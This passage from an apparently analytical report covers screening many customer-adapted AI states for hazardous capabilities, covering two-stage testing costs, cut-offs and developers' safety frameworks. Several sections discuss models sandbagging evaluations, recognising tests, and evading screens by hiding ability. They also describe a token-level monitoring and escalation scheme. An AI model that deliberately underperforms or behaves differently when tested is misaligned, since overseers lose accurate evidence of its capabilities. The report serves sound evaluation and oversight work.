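The same thing could happen with a customer's copy. A pharmaceutical company might train its assistant on thousands of exam-style biology questions. A general proxy such as WMDP would flag this copy because its score would rise, even though it wouldn't be much better at solving problems in a laboratory. Another customer's assistant might save detailed laboratory notes that help it guide a beginner through a difficult procedure. The proxy would miss this change because the notes wouldn't affect the assistant's exam score.

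For cyberattacks, a provider could measure how well scores on AISI's short suite correlate with success on the ranges. Running the suite and ten range attempts on one state costs about $4,400 in model fees at the earlier prices. Testing 29 states, enough to detect a correlation of 0.5, would cost about $130,000. Because ten attempts give only a noisy estimate of each state's success rate, the true correlation would have to be somewhat higher than 0.5 for the study to detect it. In biology, even the cheapest extra laboratory arm costs $240,000, so the same comparison would cost about $7 million. Arms of 77 people would probably also be too small to distinguish the states.

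### When a low score is false

A low score does not rule out a hazardous capability if the system could have done better. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models can deliberately underperform in evaluations (sandbagging). A system may also recognise that it is being tested and respond more cautiously than it would to an ordinary user. Both behaviours produce false negatives, in which a hazardous state looks safe.

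Repeating the test reduces random error but not this kind of error. If the base model tends to hold back on tests, its adapted versions may too, and 1,000 low scores could be little more reassuring than one. The error could also be larger on cheap tests, because a fixed list of dangerous exam questions is easy to recognise as a test, while eight weeks of questions from real beginners look much more like normal use. Cheap tests would then be least reliable for the systems that most need a full assessment.

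Refusals are easier to see, but they also distort scores. Three of the newest models in ABC-Bench refused every attempt at the task about DNA suppliers' checks, so they have no score on that task. ABC-Bench leaves refused attempts out of its averages, which is better than counting them as failures, but the remaining attempts may not be typical. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score for designing fragments is based on at most half of its attempts. The Safety Gap Toolkit's method can get an answer from a model that would have refused, but it can't recover the right answer if the model is more likely to choose a wrong one.

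Testers can look for inconsistencies, such as an adapted state that scores far below its base model, or one that does well on harmless tasks but badly on hazardous ones that need the same skills. Either result justifies another round of elicitation, though ordinary forgetting during training could also cause the drop from the base model. On 300 questions with four options each, guessing gives a score of about 25% with a standard error of 2.5 points, so a score of 15% would be strong evidence that the system was avoiding the right answers. A system that answered at random would score about 25%, the same as one that didn't know the answers and guessed.

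## When should a cheap test lead to a full assessment?

A screening proxy can miss some hazardous states and still be worth using if the provider knows roughly how many it misses and how much harm a miss could do. In two-stage testing, the provider fully assesses only the states the screen flags and leaves the others until the next round.

### The arithmetic of two stages

The outcome depends on the screen's sensitivity and specificity, and on the prevalence, which is the share of all states that are truly hazardous. For N states:

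**states flagged = N × [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]**

**expected cost = N × price of screen + states flagged × price of full assessment**

**expected misses = N × prevalence × (1 − sensitivity)**

Suppose that 10 of a provider's 1,000 adapted states are hazardous. The screen is the $20 question set, with an assumed sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95%. The full assessment is eight agentic runs and costs about $23,000 per state. The screen misses one hazardous state and flags the other nine, along with about 50 of the 990 non-hazardous ones. Fully assessing these 59 states brings the cost of the round to about $1.4 million, compared with $23 million for assessing all 1,000.

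Only 15% of the states the screen flags are hazardous, although it seldom misclassifies a state. Harmless states outnumber hazardous ones by 99 to 1, so the 5% of harmless states that it wrongly flags make up most of the flags.

If the sensitivity is 60% instead, the screen finds six hazardous states and misses four. The cost falls slightly, to $1.3 million, because there are fewer states to assess, but that figure doesn't account for the extra misses. In either case, the provider could truthfully say that over 99% of the states it cleared are harmless. This offers little reassurance, because 99% of all the states were harmless before screening.

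Specificity affects the cost much more. Each percentage point lost adds about ten false alarms, or $228,000. The round would cost about $455,000 at 99% specificity and $4.8 million at 80%.

Screening saves expert time in the same proportion. Giving all 1,000 states a 22-hour red-teaming round every month would take 132 full-time experts, while giving it only to the flagged states would take about eight.

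The number of flags is also informative. A provider that knows its screen's error rates can estimate how many states are hazardous:

**estimated prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

If the screen suddenly flagged 300 of the 1,000 states, the estimated share of hazardous states would be 29%. It is unlikely that so many customers' copies became dangerous separately. A shared change, such as an update to the base model, is a more likely cause, so the provider should assess the base model for $23,000 before spending $6.9 million on 300 copies. The estimate is too rough to detect small changes, because chance alone moves the number of flags by about 15 in either direction. The provider could not tell ten hazardous states from none.

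The full assessment can also miss hazardous states. If a system in a hazardous state succeeds in 30% of attempts, eight attempts will all fail about 6% of the time. If the cheap screen catches 90% of hazardous states, the two stages together catch about 85%.

### Where to put the cut-off

Most screens produce a score, and the provider chooses the score at which it flags a state. A lower cut-off catches more hazardous states but also sends more harmless ones to the second stage. The best choice depends on what a miss costs. If a full assessment reliably finds the hazard and prevents the harm, it is worth doing whenever:

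**chance that the state is hazardous > price of full assessment ÷ expected harm from a miss**

The expected harm is hard to estimate, but some legal definitions offer a starting point. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. If a missed state had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 billion loss, the expected harm would be $1 million, and a full assessment would be worthwhile for any state with more than a 2.3% chance of being hazardous. If the chance of the loss were one in ten, the expected harm would be $100 million, and the threshold would fall to 0.023%. A state cleared by the screen in the first example still has a 0.11% chance of being hazardous, which is above this lower threshold, so the provider should not rely on the screen at that cut-off.

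The table shows the effect of moving the cut-off. It assumes that the scores of hazardous and harmless states follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to allow a sensitivity of 90% with a specificity of 95%. The last three columns add the expected harm from misses to the cost of testing.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | States flagged | Testing cost | Total if a miss costs $1 million | Total at $10 million | Total at $100 million |
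|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.6% | 10 | $0.2 million | $4.2 million | $40 million | $400 million |
| 80% | 98.1% | 26 | $0.6 million | $2.6 million | $21 million | $201 million |
| 90% | 95.0% | 59 | $1.4 million | $2.4 million | $11 million | $101 million |
| 99% | 72.6% | 281 | $6.5 million | $6.6 million | $7.5 million | $16 million |
| 99.9% | 43.5% | 569 | $13.1 million | $13.1 million | $13.2 million | $14 million |
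| No screen, assess all | – | 1,000 | $23 million | $23 million | $23 million | $23 million |

When a miss costs $1 million, a sensitivity of 90% gives the lowest total cost. When a miss costs $100 million, the provider should set the cut-off so low that it fully assesses more than half of its states, most of them harmless.

The results in the bottom rows depend heavily on the assumed bell curves. Suppose one hazardous state in 20 deliberately underperforms on tests and scores like a harmless one. Lowering the cut-off would catch such a state only by chance. At $100 million per miss, the total in the 99.9% row would rise from $14 million to about $36 million, and assessing everything would be cheaper, at least if the full assessment could detect the underperformance.

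Vaccaro and colleagues argue that uplift studies should also reverse the usual statistical priorities, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, and lenient corrections for multiple comparisons. When a study finds no significant difference, they recommend an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter.

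A cheap screen can use the same reversal. Comparing an adapted state with its base model on 310 questions gives a difference with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Suppose a hazardous state gains 5 points. An ordinary significance test flags gains above about 3.5 points, which gives a sensitivity of about 80% and a specificity of 97.5%. An equivalence test clears a state only if the data rule out a 5-point gain, which requires an observed gain below about 2 points. Its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity 87%. For 1,000 states, 10 of them hazardous, switching to the equivalence test would raise the cost of a round from about $0.8 million to $3.1 million and reduce the expected misses from 2 to 0.5. Each miss avoided would cost about $1.6 million, which is worth paying if a miss costs $10 million.

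This calculation depends on how much risk a company will tolerate, and few companies publish that figure. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' safety policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without such a limit, an outsider can't judge whether a company's cut-off for starting a full assessment is strict or lax.

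### Screening the same state again

A provider with a weak screen could run it several times and fully assess any state that at least one run flags. If the runs make independent errors:

**sensitivity of k runs = 1 − (1 − sensitivity of one run)^k**

If a screen catches 60% of hazardous states in one run, two runs would catch 84% and three would catch 94%. More runs would also produce more false alarms, so the cost of a round would rise from $1.3 million to $2.5 million with two runs and $3.5 million with three.

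Errors are often shared, however, because a second run will probably miss the same untested skill, or the same state that holds back on tests. With q as the chance that one run misses and ρ as the correlation between the two runs' errors:

**chance that both runs miss = q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)**

The 60% screen has a miss rate, q, of 40%. If it is run twice, the chance that both runs miss is 16% if their errors are independent, 28% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 40% if they are identical.

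If a monthly screen misses a hazardous state 40% of the time, a state that stays hazardous for six months has a 0.4% chance of passing all six screens when their errors are independent, but a 40% chance when every screen misses the same states. A provider that wrongly assumes independence could underestimate this risk about a hundredfold.

A different kind of test is more likely to catch what the first one missed. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from simulated robots. It tested a staged process for upgrading a robot's skills, in which each new version went through compatibility checks and a sandbox, then ran in shadow mode, alongside the version in use but without controlling the robot. According to the paper, 40% of regressions were invisible in the sandbox but showed up in shadow runs. Skipping the checks raised the robots' success rate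 from 67.4% to 72.9%, but by the sixth round of upgrades 60% of activations were unsafe, compared with none when the checks were used. These were faults in robot skills, not hazardous capabilities, but a provider could similarly pair a question set with a test that looks more like ordinary use.

Requiring two tests to agree before a full assessment reduces false alarms but adds misses, which can make sense when the full assessment is very expensive. Suppose the full assessment is an extra arm of a laboratory trial, at $240,000 per state. Testing all 59 flagged states this way would cost about $14 million. The provider could first give each of them one agentic run at $2,829. If that test has the same error rates as the question set and its errors are independent, about 11 states remain, and the total falls to $2.7 million. Expected misses rise from one to about two, so adding the second test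 is worthwhile only if a miss costs less than about $12 million.

### Checking the states that were cleared

A provider's ordinary results don't include the screen's misses, because the provider never fully assesses the states that the screen clears. The direct way to look for misses is to fully assess a random sample of those states. If the screen has cleared 941 states, fully assessing 300 of them costs $6.9 million, about five times as much as the round of testing being checked.

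Even a perfect result leaves a good deal of doubt:

**chance of finding none ≈ (1 − share of cleared states assessed)^(number of misses)**

If the 941 cleared states included eight misses, a sample of 300 would contain none of them less than 5% of the time. With seven misses, this would happen about 7% of the time. A provider that finds no misses in the sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that there are no more than seven among the cleared states. The second stage found nine hazardous states, so the screen might have caught only nine out of 16, or 56%. A screen with 60% sensitivity leaves four misses and would pass this check about 22% of the time.

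To show that there is at most one miss, the provider would have to assess about 730 of the cleared states and find no misses, at a cost of $16.8 million. Including the original round, the total would be $18.2 million, not much less than the $23 million for assessing every state.

A provider can instead spend the same money on assessing the cleared states with the highest scores. If scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, the top 223 contain about 90% of the misses. Assessing them would cost $5.1 million, and a random sample of the same size would catch a given miss only 24% of the time. But this would overlook a state that hides its ability and scores very low, so some of the states to assess should still be chosen at random.

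The provider can also test the screen on states known to be hazardous. It gives 30 copies of the system a dangerous skill, through training or stored procedures, uses a full assessment to confirm that each copy has the skill, and then screens them. If the screen flags all 30, its sensitivity for states of that kind is at least 90%, with 95% confidence. This costs about $690,000, plus the work of creating and containing the copies. Using a similar but harmless skill would be safer. The result may still overstate the screen's sensitivity, because whoever adds a skill on purpose knows what it is and can hardly avoid choosing one that the screen covers.

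### Developers' rules for testing again

OpenAI has the most explicit two-stage system, with automated tests for every covered model and deep dives where its safety group wants more evidence. The 2025 framework calls for tests with "high precision and high recall", but sets no target for either. Recall means sensitivity, and precision is the share of flags that are correct, which was 15% in the first example. The framework also mentions periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests. These would check models the tests had cleared, but the framework sets no schedule or sample size.

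The framework also covers some changes to a product whose model stays the same. Allowing customers to fine-tune a model, releasing its weights or adding significant features can require a new review if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. A new memory feature could count as such a change, but it is less clear that what the memory contains six months later would.

In its newer governance framework, OpenAI accepts that cheap tests are better at ruling a hazard out than at establishing one. The company has sometimes treated models as over a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they were. A provider could likewise skip the second stage and put stronger safeguards on all 59 of its flagged states, which is cheaper if the safeguards cost less than $23,000 per state. About 50 customers would then have unnecessary restrictions.

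Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a new frontier model gets a full "critical capability assessment" before its first external release, though some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, are exempt. A later version needs another assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the company believes this could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. To judge this, Google DeepMind looks at the new version's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks, and may also run lighter versions of its hazard tests.

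Google DeepMind compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, so small changes can add up to trigger a new assessment. If each update adds half a point to a score and a rise of 5 points counts as material, the tenth update would trigger one. Comparing each version only with the previous one would never do so. OpenAI's framework does not specify which earlier version to use as the baseline for judging an incremental update.

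Two features of Google DeepMind's rules are less suited to systems that keep changing. The first check relies partly on general benchmarks, whose scores barely change when a system learns one narrow, dangerous skill. The company also runs these checks when a post-training run is complete, but a product that trains continuously has no obvious end point, and a customer's copy that changes only by storing memories has no training run.

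The framework also has "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. If a model reaches an alert threshold but is still far from the critical level, Google DeepMind may move the threshold. This is reasonable when a full assessment has shown that the threshold was too cautious, but it would be a bad sign if the threshold moved every time a model reached it.

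Anthropic has no cyberattack threshold to adjust, because version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped the category, according to Anterola and colleagues. The company still tests for these capabilities, but the policy does not commit it to any particular safeguards if a model scores high. They also point out that the same model could meet OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold, which is based on what the model can do, without meeting Google DeepMind's, which is based on the expected harm. Evaluators therefore have to measure a screen's sensitivity separately for each company's definition of a hazard.

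European rules have shaped some of these triggers. OpenAI's governance framework also serves as its public summary for the EU's code of practice. Under the framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could make that reasoning fail. Google DeepMind's test for later versions uses the same idea. A full assessment is then due when the reasoning stops holding, whatever the date. A fixed schedule is easier for outsiders to check. Anterola and colleagues report that METR found requirements on how often to test in nine of 12 company policies.

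### Which results carry over to a new version

Developers seem to repeat automated tests on minor versions more readily than tests with people. Anthropic reused expert results for Claude Mythos Preview, while OpenAI reran old jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra. These are only two cases, and the second concerns safeguards, but they are consistent with what we would expect from the costs.

Some tests become unnecessary once a product has strong safeguards. OpenAI's framework applies to an update if it might reach a threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report does not address. A provider that already protects every copy as if it were above the "High" threshold therefore needs to screen only for "Critical". The monthly screening programme in the first example costs about $16,400 per state per year. If the safeguards cost less than that for each copy, protecting every copy would be cheaper than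 looking for the ten that need it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company went through the two stages with Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided on preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. It then ran more evaluations and concluded 25 days later, on 1 September, that Astra did meet the threshold.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI acted before it had the final result. The company began to monitor all use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for work on the model. Many research jobs stayed on hold until they met the new standard. A false alarm can therefore lead to these interim measures as well as a second test. OpenAI puts the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing it covers. If a customer's copy cost $10,000 a month to run, monitoring the 50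 falsely flagged copies for 25 days would cost about $82,000, far less than the $1.1 million for assessing them. On these figures, a provider can afford to monitor every flagged state while it waits.

The monitoring system first checks every token that a model produces, using detectors that need little computing, and passes suspicious activity to automated investigators that need more. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A provider needs a similar rule to pause when capability tests leave it uncertain, because some full assessments will be inconclusive.

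### Critics and developers on discretion

Critics object mainly to how much the companies leave to their own judgement. The 12 policies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments. A company that matched its best peer on every point would score 54%, so the low scores are not due only to an immature science. The study scored written commitments, and a company's actual testing may be better or worse. It also predates Google DeepMind's 2026 revision.

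*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance organisation, welcomes the clearer rules on when Google DeepMind reassesses new versions, but criticises the framework for not explaining who can block a release, what happens when internal teams disagree, or when outside experts become involved. Anthropic, by comparison, has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

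Other critics worry that cheap tests will displace full assessments. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the deep dives happen less often than the cheap tests. Shortly before the 2025 framework came out, there were reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, replied that automation had helped the company to strike "a good balance". That may be true, but a short review is reliable only if the cheap tests rarely miss dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI has not published how often they miss them.

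Developers can reasonably argue for some discretion in deciding whether a test result calls for a full assessment. Google DeepMind says the science of risk assessment is still developing and expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis. A fixed cut-off can also give a wrong answer that an expert would catch, for example if a score rose only because the test's questions had leaked into the training data. OpenAI plans for its revised framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and external release.

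Discretion works best when there are few decisions to make. A safety group can discuss four new models a year at length. A provider that screens 1,000 states every month would have about 700 flags a year, nearly three for every working day. It would also have about 11,300 clearances, which the software's cut-off would decide without anyone looking at them individually.
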